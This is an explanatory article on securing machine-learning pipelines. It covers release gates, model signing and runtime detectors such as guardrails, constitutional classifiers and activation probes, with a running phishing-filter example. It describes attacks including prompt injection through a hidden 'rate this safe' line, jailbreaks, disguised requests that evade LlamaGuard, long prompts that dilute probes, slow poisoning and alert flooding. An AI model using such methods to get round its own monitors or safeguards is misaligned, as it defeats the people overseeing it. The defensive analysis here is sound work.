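# Security defences in machine-learning operations: where monitoring, retraining and model updates belong

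## The machine-learning pipeline and the attacks on a model in use

Machine-learning operations, or MLOps, is the practice of building, running and updating machine-learning models through a pipeline, a repeatable series of automated steps from collecting data to training, testing, releasing and monitoring a model. MLOps grew out of DevOps, a way of working in which software developers and the people who run the software share one automated process and release small changes often. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on these pipelines, dates MLOps to 2015 and lists Netflix, Uber and DoorDash among the companies that have fully adopted it.

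Companies built such pipelines for speed and consistency, but the pipelines also determine how soon operators notice an attack and how long a fix takes to reach users. Attackers can reach a model once it is answering real requests. A runtime defence is any measure that detects, blocks or responds to attacks while the model is in use. Which part of the pipeline deserves most of the security effort is disputed.

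### A phishing filter as an example

In this example, with invented figures, a fictional email provider uses a model to filter phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, from ordinary mail. The filter handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are phishing. Users label 10,000 messages a day as phishing or harmless. The provider takes seven days to confirm those labels and retrains the filter once a week.

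Attacks make up only one message in a thousand, and users label only one in a hundred. If users chose messages at random, a day's labels would cover about ten of the 1,000 attacks. People report suspicious mail more readily than dull mail, so a real provider would probably do better. The seven-day label delay, the time between a model's decision and reliable knowledge of whether it was right, is harder to overcome. Some 70,000 labels are always waiting for confirmation, and the provider has no confirmed knowledge of how the filter did over the past week.

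### The nine stages

*Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a white paper published in August 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), splits the pipeline into nine stages. OpenSSF, a community body, based the scheme on a reference architecture from the telecoms company Ericsson.

The pipeline starts with planning and design. The email provider decides what its filter has to catch, works out who might attack it and how, and chooses a minimum set of security controls. That design governs data engineering, which turns raw data, in this case messages and user labels, into usable datasets. Engineers clean the data and record where each item came from. OpenSSF advises them to give every source a level of trust and never to overwrite the original data.

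In the third stage, experimentation, data scientists use the datasets, and often the weights of an existing model (the numbers that training adjusts), to try out algorithms and settings. They hand on a candidate model and the code that produced it. In the fourth stage, pipeline development and testing, engineers automate this work in two workflows. The training pipeline makes models, and the inference pipeline feeds new messages to a model and returns its outputs. The engineers also keep a signed reference model from the experiments, because the training pipeline, given the same inputs, should produce a model that behaves much like it.

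Continuous integration, the fifth stage, tests each change to the code and turns the two workflows into installable packages. Continuous delivery then puts both packaged pipelines and trained models into the live environment. Pipelines and models are updated at different rates. The phishing filter gets a new model every week, while the pipeline that makes the model may stay the same for months.

The seventh stage is continuous training, which is automatic retraining on new data. A schedule, a measured change or an incident can start it. It takes raw data and the training pipeline as inputs and produces a new trained model, along with logs that the next round uses. The eighth stage, serving, runs a released model to answer real requests, in this case with a million verdicts a day. Monitoring measures the model's inputs, outputs and errors in aggregate over time. It can lead operators to retrain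 the model or return to an earlier version (a rollback). OpenSSF lists continuous training before serving, but it happens after monitoring because it repeats the earlier stages with data that arrived after release.

The model registry sits between training and serving, and stores approved model versions with a record of how each was made. A good record covers the parameters, the architecture and the training data. A cryptographic signature lets the live environment check that the file it is about to load is the approved one, and a signed older version gives operators a known good state to go back to. OpenSSF notes that running the same pipeline twice is unlikely to yield the same model, so the stored copy matters more than the instructions for rebuilding it. *Towards Secure MLOps* points out that an attacker who can alter the registry may get a compromised model approved for release.

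### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

In an ordinary program, engineers write the rules and can correct one that fails. A hand-written mail filter, for example, might contain a line that blocks messages linking to a certain domain, and when phishers move to another domain, an engineer adds another line. A trained filter has no such line, because it classifies messages using a great many weights, all of them learned from the training data.

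Such a model can also become less accurate even if its code doesn't change. If phishers switch from fake bank notices to fake parcel notices, a filter that learned from the bank notices will miss more of them. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between that data and the right answer. It happens without an attacker, which is one reason attacks can be hard to detect.

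Engineers usually repair a model by adding examples and training it again, which changes weights that the model also uses for every other message. A fix for parcel notices might therefore make the filter worse at something else, so the provider has to retest the whole model. Putting a hand-written rule in front of the model is quick, but it leaves the weakness inside the model. Engineers also cannot find a fault just by reading the weights. They depend on indirect tests, and according to OpenSSF, current tools for explaining a model's decisions have only a limited ability to reveal a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input.

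OpenSSF adds that many of the available defences work only with some probability, which makes them weak against an attacker who can keep trying. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, of getting through at least once. Real attempts are seldom independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

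### Four attacks that matter at runtime

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the standard vocabulary for these attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The report traces the attacks to the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, which exposes a model to threats beyond those that ordinary software faces.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. NIST calls this attack evasion. The phisher rewords a message, swaps a few characters or moves the text into an image until the filter lets it pass. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites research in which small changes to a file's bytes got malware past Cylance, an antivirus product based on machine learning, and similar work on detectors of malicious domain names. The attack and the wrong verdict both happen at serving,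 but unless something else flags the message, the error first shows in monitoring, once confirmed labels arrive.

Poisoning means corrupting training data or labels so that the model trained on them misbehaves. A model in use can be poisoned through the new data used to retrain it. The phisher opens many accounts, sends messages between them and labels them all harmless, and the next weekly retraining uses those labels. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned continuously from public conversations on social media, degraded rapidly after a coordinated group fed it abuse. Attackers also submitted borderline malware samples to VirusTotal, a shared scanning service, until the boundary between malware and harmless software had shifted in several commercial detectors. The survey also reports experiments in which corrupting 0.01 per cent of a dataset was enough to cause targeted errors while overall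 accuracy held steady. In the phishing filter, 0.01 per cent of a week's 70,000 labels is seven labels, though the result may not carry over to a mail filter, which also trains on older data.

Poisoning enters through data engineering or continuous training, and its effects first appear at serving, after the retrained model is released. Slow poisoning is harder to catch: OpenSSF describes an attacker who feeds in legitimate-looking samples that pass the security checks, so the model drifts a little with each retraining and never sets off the drift alarm. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for building security into each phase of MLOps, warns of the same tactic during monitoring.

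In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. Researchers have cloned commercial translation systems this way. An attacker with a mailbox at the email provider could send test messages to it and note which ones land in the junk folder. Besides being stolen, the copy lets the attacker develop adversarial examples in private. The security firm Kaspersky showed that inputs developed against a local component could also fool antimalware models in the cloud. Extraction happens at the serving stage and does not change the model's error rate, since the model may answer every query correctly. Monitoring can therefore detect it only through an unusual volume or pattern of requests, if at all.

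Prompt injection affects language models, which receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text. The attacker adds instructions to that text. Cisco distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the model's input, from indirect injection, in which they arrive through a third-party channel such as a web page or a document. If the email provider used a language model as its filter, a phishing message could contain a hidden line telling the model to rate the message as safe. The attack enters at serving, and its effects appear at the same stage, as an answer or action that nobody asked for. OpenSSF wrote mainly about classical machine learning, and the list of ten threats it uses, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, does not include prompt injection.

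| Attack | Enters at | First shows at |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Serving | Monitoring, after the label delay |
| Poisoning through fresh data | Data engineering or continuous training | Serving, after the next release |
| Model extraction | Serving | Monitoring, as unusual query patterns, or never |
| Prompt injection | Serving | Serving, in the answer or action |

Attackers can target the monitoring itself. In one of OpenSSF's scenarios, an attacker sends statistically extreme but harmless inputs to trigger repeated drift alerts, until the operators stop paying attention and miss a real failure.

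### The wider map

*Towards Secure MLOps* places these attacks among 29 techniques from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE, and sorts them into three families. Design and Setup covers accounts, configuration and shared infrastructure. Model Development and Evaluation covers data, training and the resulting models. Operations covers everything that a running model exposes to users and networks. The survey also marks which techniques are already known in ordinary IT security. These include all six in Design and Setup, such as phishing for staff passwords and abuse of valid accounts, but none of the nine in Model Development and Evaluation and only two of the 14 in Operations. Attackers used one of those two in the ShadowRay campaign, when they took over more than 5,000 servers running machine-learning workloads through an interface that lacked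 authentication.

The survey gives a supporting case for 26 of the 29 techniques. Some cases are crimes, while others are red-team exercises (attacks that a friendly team stages to find weaknesses) or laboratory demonstrations, so the map is better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often they do it.

Evasion, extraction and prompt injection all fall under Operations, and poisoning falls under Model Development and Evaluation. Placing poisoning there suits a model that a team trains once. The phishing filter, however, trains every week on what its users, including attackers, sent the week before, so its development continues while it is in use. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) describe a lifecycle of 32 stages with a feedback loop that can carry hostile input from the running application back into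 the training data. They derived this lifecycle from earlier literature, not from measurements. They also warn that updates often spread automatically, without review.

Batzolis and colleagues observe that people who attack a running model are often its legitimate users, and that they arrive after the pre-release controls have been applied. This supports placing defences at serving. But they also hold that controls around a deployed model can seldom undo a compromise from the training stages, which supports catching it earlier.

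There are three views on where the main security effort should go. Some people would put it into checks at every stage and before every release, so that a compromised or fragile model never reaches users. Others favour separate detectors around the model that check requests and answers as they pass, and that engineers can change without touching the model. A third group would retrain the model when attacks appear, because they think only changing the model removes the weakness. An organisation can combine all three, and the email provider probably should, so the disagreement is about which to build first and which to favour when money and staff are short.

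## The case for security checks at every stage and before every release

Software companies used to leave security to a review at the end of a project. According to OpenSSF, weaknesses from early in development often went unnoticed until release, which made them riskier and more expensive to fix. DevSecOps (development, security and operations) moved the checks earlier, so that every change to the code triggers automatic scans. People who favour checks before release want to treat models the same way, with a release gate at each stage, meaning an automated or human check that a model must pass before it moves on.

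Supporters of checks before release argue that a fault stopped at that point never has to be handled at runtime. Suppose the email provider releases a poisoned filter. Because of the seven-day label delay, the filter will have classified about seven million messages, 7,000 of them phishing, before the first confirmed labels for those messages arrive. The provider can then go back to an older version, but any phishing the filter let through has already reached users.

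Retraining strengthens the case for repeated checks. A company that trains a model once can examine it once, but the email provider releases 52 filters a year, each trained partly on messages and labels that attackers may have supplied. If one filter passes its checks, that is little evidence that the next is safe. OpenSSF therefore wants teams to treat every round of training as a possible point of vulnerability. It adds that frequent updates leave little time for manual review, so most of the checks have to run automatically.

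### Checks on data and code

The earliest checks concern data. Once engineers have given each source a level of trust, OpenSSF advises them to store data from different levels separately, with separate access rights, and to keep cleaning jobs from mixing it. Data from a less trusted source needs extra vetting before it is used in training. The email provider might give its own analysts' labels the highest level of trust, labels from long-standing users a middle level, and labels from accounts opened last week the lowest.

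A gate needs to check the mix of data sources as well as each source. In one of OpenSSF's scenarios, an attacker, often an insider, edits a configuration file so that training draws 70 per cent of its data from the weaker source instead of 50. Every item is unchanged and still acceptable, so the standard validation checks may find nothing wrong. Comparing the mix with the approved one would catch the change.

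Engineers also need lineage, a record of which data went into which model. OpenSSF recommends GUAC, an open-source tool that can trace a bad prediction back to the dataset behind it and, when a data source turns out to be malicious, list the models that need retraining. If the email provider discovers that 300 accounts have been labelling phishing as harmless since June, it can use lineage to find which weekly filters were trained on those labels. Without lineage, it would have to distrust every filter trained since June.

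Other tools check that data has the right format and follows set rules, and flag unusual values. They are poor at detecting attacks that resemble the effects of real events. For example, a sudden wave of messages about unpaid parcel duty could be a phishing campaign or the result of a real change in customs rules, and OpenSSF accepts that only a subject expert can tell which.

A training pipeline uses dozens of outside libraries, and a dependency scanner compares their versions with lists of known vulnerabilities. It works best with a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of everything in a package. Scanning matters because attackers can get into a pipeline without touching its data. In a dependency confusion attack, for example, the attacker publishes a malicious library under a name similar to that of a company's internal library, and the automated build downloads the malicious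 one instead. The malicious code then runs with the pipeline's access rights and can plant a backdoor in every model the pipeline makes.

### Signing and verifying a model

Someone could alter a finished model as it moves from the training system to the registry and then to the serving environment. Signing the model makes such a change detectable. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI, sets out the procedure. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard file format for it.

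A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the configuration and, for a language model, the tokenizer that splits text into units. The signing program computes a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It lists the hashes in a manifest and puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same files always give the same manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key, which only the signer holds, and writes the signature to a separate file, leaving the model files unchanged.

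One signature covers the whole list of file hashes. If engineers signed each file separately, an attacker could combine last year's configuration with this week's weights, and both signatures would still be valid. Giving each file its own hash also saves time with large models, because computers can hash the files in parallel and a user who needs only some of them can check just those.

To verify the model, the serving environment first checks whether the signer is trusted. It confirms the signature with the signer's public key and reads the expected hashes from the manifest. Then it hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results. The model passes only if every hash matches.

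The Coalition for Secure AI advises producers to sign a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter it before it is signed, and the signature would then certify the altered version. Users should verify the signature after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it into memory. At that point they can also apply their own rules, such as a ban on pickle, a file format that can run hidden code when opened.

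These tools are fairly new. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version of the signing software in April 2025 (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*), and the file format followed in June. NVIDIA reports that it has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025.

Signing a model eliminates the risk of tampering by a malicious distributor only if users verify the signature and insist on the right signer. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore goes too far when it claims that signing completely eliminates this risk. An attacker can sign an altered model with their own key, and a check that accepts any valid signature will let it in. The signature on an old model also stays valid, so an attacker could reinstall a version with a known weakness. OpenSSF recommends version control to prevent this.

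Even when everyone follows the procedure, a valid signature proves only that a known party signed these exact files, not that the model is sound. If phishers poisoned the labels before training, the provider will sign the poisoned filter and the signature will still pass verification in the serving environment. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

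### Evidence that the model is sound

In robustness tests, engineers attack the candidate model with altered inputs or simulated attempts to corrupt its training, and measure how much its performance drops. Open-source toolkits supply ready-made attacks, and engineers can rerun the same tests after each retraining to see whether an old weakness has returned.

The choice of test data can decide the result. OpenSSF asks teams to keep data in chronological order, which for the phishing filter means training on older messages and testing on newer ones. If the provider shuffled them, messages from one campaign would end up in both sets, and the filter would score well on campaigns it had been trained on. Test data also needs as much protection as training data, because an attacker who can add mislabelled messages to the test set can get a bad filter through the check without changing the filter.

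A signed training record documents a model's history. Google (2023) acknowledged that a signature can't establish everything about a model, and pointed to SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for describing how a team built its software. For a model, the record identifies the training process and its inputs, and the responsible party signs it. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this a provenance claim, as opposed to an integrity claim, which concerns only the files. The Coalition also allows property claims, such as that the model reached a certain score on a given test.

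All these claims depend on the signer's honesty. The Coalition for Secure AI expects users to stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied, but someone has to discover the lie first. Early support for signed provenance was also limited. The 2025 signing format covered the files and their hashes, and its developers left signed provenance to later releases.

OpenSSF suggests a way to rely less on the signer's honesty about test scores. Engineers can run the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from everyone else, including the machine's owner. The hardware then issues a signed statement that ties together the model, the test dataset and the score. Deployment software uses this statement to admit only models that score above a set threshold. This prevents anyone from inventing a better score or misreporting it by mistake.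 The test data never leaves the protected area, so nobody can tune the model to it.

This prevents false reporting, but the test itself can still be poor. OpenSSF assumes that the dataset covers most of the inputs the model will meet, and concedes that the model remains as opaque as before. Phishers work to produce messages unlike those in any existing dataset, so an honestly reported score could be a poor guide to how the model will handle next week's messages. The provider would also have to renew the protected dataset often, and whoever chooses the new messages gains influence over the result. OpenSSF proposes the method for safety-critical systems and reports no trial of it.

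### A release policy in full

*SecMLOps* combines these checks into a single security policy for a pedestrian detector, a model that finds people in street images for self-driving cars. The paper also tests some of the defences on the detector.

SecMLOps divides the work of securing a machine-learning system among eight roles. A business stakeholder sets the security strategy and identifies the laws and standards that apply. A solution architect designs the system and models the threats to it. Data engineers protect the data, data scientists train the model to withstand attacks, and software engineers write the surrounding code securely. A DevOps engineer builds checks into the automated pipeline, an MLOps engineer coordinates all this technical work, and a SecMLOps engineer tests security and leads the response to incidents.

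The policy requires a signed record of training for every deployed model, covering dataset versions, settings and infrastructure. A data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer must both approve each new version. The team compares new data with a "golden" reference set of verified clean samples, equal in size to at least 10 per cent of the training data. Data that deviates too far goes into quarantine until two people have reviewed it. Before release, a model must keep at least 80 per cent of its baseline performance under two standard attacks of stated strength. For emergencies, the team keeps "safe mode" models that put security ahead of performance, and it must be able to return at once to the last verified version.

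The 80 per cent rule has the most evidence behind it. The paper reports a miss rate, roughly the share of pedestrians that the detector overlooks. Subtracting the miss rate from 100 gives a rough measure of performance. The baseline is the undefended model without an attack, which had a miss rate of 9.9 per cent. Under the two attacks, and across four groups of pedestrians, the defended model kept between 85 and 94 per cent of baseline performance, while the undefended model kept between 64 and 72 per cent. The rule therefore passes the defended model and fails the undefended one, but any threshold from 73 to 85 per cent would do the same. The experiments support a threshold in that range, but not 80 in particular.

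The rule also depends on how a team reads "performance", which the policy doesn't define. On the reading above, a detector could miss about 28 per cent of pedestrians under attack, nearly three times the baseline, and still pass. If the team allowed the miss rate to rise only by a quarter, to about 12.4 per cent, even the defended model would fail, because it missed 14.9 per cent under the milder attack. The second reading seems more relevant for a car.

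The policy's limit of 0.03 also restricts the two attacks differently. The fast gradient sign method shifts an image's pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error, and the limit caps the size of that shift. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that makes the model wrong, then goes slightly further. The limit applies only to that extra step, so it is a poor measure of how strong a DeepFool attack the model survived.

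The other rules have less evidence behind them. For the 10 per cent reference set, *SecMLOps* cites a 2017 paper on defences against poisoning, but its own experiments never vary the size of the set. The experiments test four training techniques, but not double approval or the safe-mode models. Nobody has measured the effect of those two rules here, though both seem sensible on ordinary security reasoning. Two approvers make it harder for one dishonest or careless person to release a bad model, and a team in the middle of an attack has no time to train a fallback.

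The numbers don't apply to other systems, as *SecMLOps* warns. A limit on pixel changes can't be applied to the wording of an email. A reference set of 10 per cent would be 7,000 of the phishing filter's 70,000 weekly labels, but if the provider picked them at random, only about seven would be phishing messages. Seven examples are too few to reveal a change in how phishers write, so the provider would have to add verified attacks. A small company also can't fill eight roles, and the paper accepts that merging them weakens the separation of duties behind the double approval.

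### Where the tools fall short

Current tools for automating these gates are uneven. OpenSSF promotes many of them, which makes its criticism more credible. It found that widely used dependency scanners are only partly useful for machine learning and fall short on model weights, the origin of training data and robustness to attack. Code scanners also have gaps. They can flag a dangerous command or a careless file permission, but they miss a training script that fails to normalise its inputs or an evaluation script that tests too little.

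The tools for documenting and assessing security also have gaps. OpenSSF judged that CycloneDX, a common format for software inventories, didn't yet cover key parts of machine-learning pipelines, although the latest version of SPDX, a rival format, can record some information about AI. SAMM, a popular scheme for rating a company's security practices, omits continuous training and the risks of a model in use.

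These gaps matter because they lie where models differ most from ordinary software. The email provider could pass every dependency scan and verify every signature, and attackers could still poison its weekly labels. It would need to build the missing checks itself, starting with the labels, or combine several specialist tools.

### Attacks that no test includes

Critics object mainly that a gate tests only for known attacks. In *SecMLOps*, for example, a model passes the robustness test by withstanding two named attacks, and the authors acknowledge that the attacks in their experiments may not represent the full range of threats. An adaptive attacker, who changes method in response to the defence, has good reason to try a different attack.

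Supporters can reply that many of the checks don't depend on knowing the attack. Tampering changes a file's hash whether the intruder used a stolen password or a new method. A rule that limits the share of training data from new accounts limits all poisoning through those accounts, whatever the messages contain. Lineage helps even after a gate has failed, because the provider can use it to identify which models and data to discard. After each incident, engineers can also add the attack to the test set to catch the same weakness in later models before release.

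That reply is convincing for tampering and fairly good for poisoning, where the attacker has to get something past the provider before release. It is much weaker for evasion. The phisher can wait until the filter is live and then rewrite messages until one gets through, and nothing in the filter's files or history will look wrong.

The delay in labels makes this worse. When the provider releases a new filter, its newest confirmed messages are already seven days old, and they are fourteen days old by the time the next filter replaces it. If a phisher starts a new kind of campaign the day after release, no gate has tested the filter against that campaign. Prompt injection poses the same problem for a provider that uses a language model, because the attacker can write the hidden instructions long after the model has passed its tests.

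OpenSSF also argues that early checks save money because problems found later cost more overall. It gives no figures for machine learning, and it admits that the checks can slow development at first and meet resistance from staff. The saving is most plausible for cheap automatic checks such as signatures and limits on data sources, which work the same way every week. Robustness tests must be updated constantly to stay useful, and against a phisher who rewrites messages daily, even a well-kept test set will be out of date for part of every week.

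## The case for separate detectors around the model in use

The email provider can't test its filter against next week's phishing, but it can put a detector around the filter and update it when those attacks arrive. A detector can block or flag single requests, answers or whole sequences of requests. It is usually much smaller than the model it protects. Engineers can retrain, test and replace it within a day or so, and remove it if it blocks too much.

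Most recent work on detectors concerns language models. Developers call these detectors guardrails and mainly want them to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its makers trained it to refuse. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, describe the customer-service assistant of Transurban, a toll-road company. The old assistant used fixed menus and gave only answers that staff had written in advance. Its replacement, built on a language model, can write anything. Yang and colleagues argue against making such a model safer through further training, because this takes a lot of computing and can make the model less useful for ordinary questions. A guardrail inspects the text outside the model and does not change the model's weights.

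If the provider leaves the weights alone, it also doesn't have to retest the whole filter, because changing a detector only alters which messages that detector stops. Many companies rent a language model from a supplier and can't change its weights, so detectors are one of the few runtime defences they can change themselves.

But a detector soon falls behind if nobody updates it. Yang and colleagues gave LlamaGuard, a well-known guardrail with eight billion weights, 100 harmful requests in plain language, and it blocked 72. When they disguised the same requests in three ways that weren't in its training data, it blocked 50, 20 and 12 per cent. The test was small, but a fall from 72 to 12 per cent is too large to attribute to chance. The case for detectors therefore depends on how fast their owners can replace them.

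### One message on its way through

Suppose the provider uses a language model as its filter, and a phishing message arrives with a hidden instruction to rate it as safe. An input check reads the message first, including the hidden text, and gives it a score. If the score is over a threshold, the message goes into quarantine and the model never reads it. Otherwise the model reads it and writes a verdict with a short reason. An output check then reads the message, verdict and reason together, and should hold back any message that contains instructions to the filter and that the model rated safe. The system logs the scores from both checks, the verdict, and the version numbers of the model and the detectors. Analysts can use the log to find similar messages and see which version let them through.

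Both checks act before the user sees anything, so they delay every message. Half a second hardly matters for email, but it is annoying in a chat. Reviewing messages after delivery adds no delay and leaves time for slower methods, such as a large model or a human analyst, but attacks reach people in the meantime. Say the filter misses 100 of the day's 1,000 phishing messages and the review catches them all. If the review takes an hour, about four of them are in mailboxes at any moment, and if it takes a day, about 100. The provider can remove a message from a mailbox after the review, but it can't undo the theft of a password that someone has already typed into a fake website.

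A detector can also check a long answer while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output check for Anthropic's language model Claude that scores the answer so far after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. Users don't have to wait for a complete answer, though they may see the beginning of a bad one. The connection between detector and model also needs testing. An error in Anthropic's test set-up let up to 128 more tokens through after the detector had raised a flag, and one attacker's report looked like a complete success until the team found the error.

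### Four kinds of detector

An input classifier reads the request. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each kind, and other programs translated and paraphrased them and added known styles of attack. The team then trained a smaller language model to distinguish permitted content from forbidden content. If the rules change, engineers edit the list and generate new examples. The permitted examples matter as much as the forbidden ones, because without them the classifier would learn to block anything that mentions chemistry.

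An output classifier checks the model's answer, so it can catch a harmful one even when the request looked innocent. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system, about 14 per cent succeeded against the model's safety training alone. An input classifier cut that to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5 per cent.

Some answers look harmless until one reads the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the pair of classifiers in Anthropic's first system with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It took about 50 per cent more compute to run than the older pair. Paid attackers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design, roughly half the rate. An ordinary phishing filter gains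 much less from having its input and output read together, since it outputs only "phishing" or "harmless".

A linear probe looks for harm in a language model's activations instead of reading the text. The activations are the long list of numbers that each layer produces while the model processes a token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score, z = w·a + b, where a stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant. A standard function then turns z into a probability of harm. Because the main model has already computed the activations, a probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with some eight billion for even a small separate classifier.

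Training a probe is less simple, because the labels describe whole conversations but the probe has to judge a conversation while the model is still writing. If two conversations begin with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent estimate of harm on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens and weighted each position in proportion to the exponential of its score, so that training concentrates on the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built on a small Claude model, though it flagged harmless science questions more often.

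Detectors can miss attacks in long texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole input missed 99 per cent of attacks placed in very long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweighed a few harmful lines. The probe they chose takes weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3 per cent, without training on long texts, which had raised training costs 22-fold.

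The argument for separate components applies less well to probes than to the other kinds of detector. Probes need access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model seldom has, and engineers have to retrain them whenever a new main model produces different activations.

A tracker looks at sequences of queries from one account. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed it against attackers who send a model one slightly altered input after another and learn from its replies. Each query may look harmless on its own, so the tracker checks whether the queries are suspiciously alike. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a tracker that stores an account's last k queries and raises an alarm if their average distance from the next query falls below a threshold. For the email provider, this could expose a phisher who keeps sending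 variants of one message to a test mailbox.

Many harmless queries are also similar to each other. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. Similarly, an email provider would see near-identical messages from a shop that sends every customer the same receipt. A tracker also cannot detect an attacker who works entirely offline, for instance on a stolen copy of the model.

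### What a two-step check costs

Running a good classifier on every request is expensive, so many systems use a cheap first step on everything and send only the suspicious requests to a better second step. The average cost is

c1 + p × c2

where c1 is the cost of the first step, c2 the cost of the second, and p the share of requests that go on to the second, with both costs as shares of the main model's computing. If the first step costs 0.5 per cent, the second 25 per cent, and 5 per cent of requests go on, the total is 0.5 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.75 per cent. Running the second step on everything would cost 25.

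Most of that 1.75 per cent comes from the second step, so the total depends heavily on p. If a wave of odd-looking mail raised p to 20 per cent, the total would rise to 5.5 per cent. The first step can tolerate false alarms, since a flag only leads to a closer look, but it can't miss many attacks. If it flags 95 per cent of attacks and the second step stops 90 per cent of those, together they stop 85.5 per cent. Improving the second step could raise that to at most 95 per cent.

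The formula matches what Cunningham and colleagues measured. In their first two-step version, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10 per cent of traffic to it. If the second classifier's compute is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, with the first step accounting for 77 per cent. They then replaced the first classifier with a probe that used almost no compute and passed on 5.5 per cent of traffic, which lowers the total to about 0.055 and matches the eightfold reduction they report.

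### The record of Anthropic's and Google's detectors

Anthropic built two versions of its 2025 system. The first covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, with up to $15,000 on offer for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. None of the 113 reports they submitted described an attack that got usable answers to all ten test questions. But this version refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to accept. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version, limited to chemical weapons, which added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate. It stopped over 95 per cent of a set of automated attacks, against 14 per cent for the unguarded model, but the human attackers never tested it. Anthropic's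 *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

The 2026 system runs a probe on all traffic and a classifier on the suspicious 5.5 per cent, and bases its final score on both. For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran it in shadow mode on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have blocked. It flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073 per cent of live traffic. That is a fairer baseline than the 0.38 per cent from 2025, which they use for comparison, and it makes the drop much smaller. The saving in computing is more impressive, as the new system uses 3.5 per cent of the computing the older detectors needed. If those still added about 23.7 per cent to the model's computing, the new one would add a little under 1 per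 cent.

The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. The older system's rate would predict 3.7 serious weaknesses, but even at that rate, one or none would turn up by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also broke the earlier two-step version completely, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

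Google DeepMind has added probes to public versions of Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks, and experiments by Kramár and colleagues informed that release. The probes in those experiments read only the input and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job, with a similar overall error. Sending the least certain 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the error below that of either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

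Since real attacks are rare, the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The chosen probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding requests, about 7 per cent of harmless security questions worded much like attacks, and 11 per cent of longer harmless conversations about security. These rates come from test sets, so they don't measure how often Gemini wrongly refuses its users.

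| System | Design | Computing | Refusals or false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, cheaper version | Input classifier and token-by-token output classifier | Adds 23.7% to the model's running cost | 0.38 points more refusals, in 5,000 conversations |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Probe on all traffic, classifier on 5.5% | 3.5% of the older detectors' cost | 0.05% of live traffic flagged, in shadow mode |
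| Kramár and colleagues, chosen probe | Probe on inputs | Under 1/10,000 of a language-model classifier | 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, in tests |

For the email provider, even 0.05 per cent would mean 500 flagged messages a day, half the number of phishing messages. Most of the harmless ones would have to go to a second check or a quarantine folder, because nobody would tolerate the provider deleting them.

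### From a handful of attacks to a new detector

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers get good at repairing the detector they have instead of waiting for one that resists every attack. First, a slower review finds a few successful attacks after the model has answered. A language model then writes up to 1,000 variants of each attack strategy, keeping the style and changing the harmful request. Engineers retrain the detector on these variants mixed with harmless queries, set its threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless queries as before, and release it if it passes.

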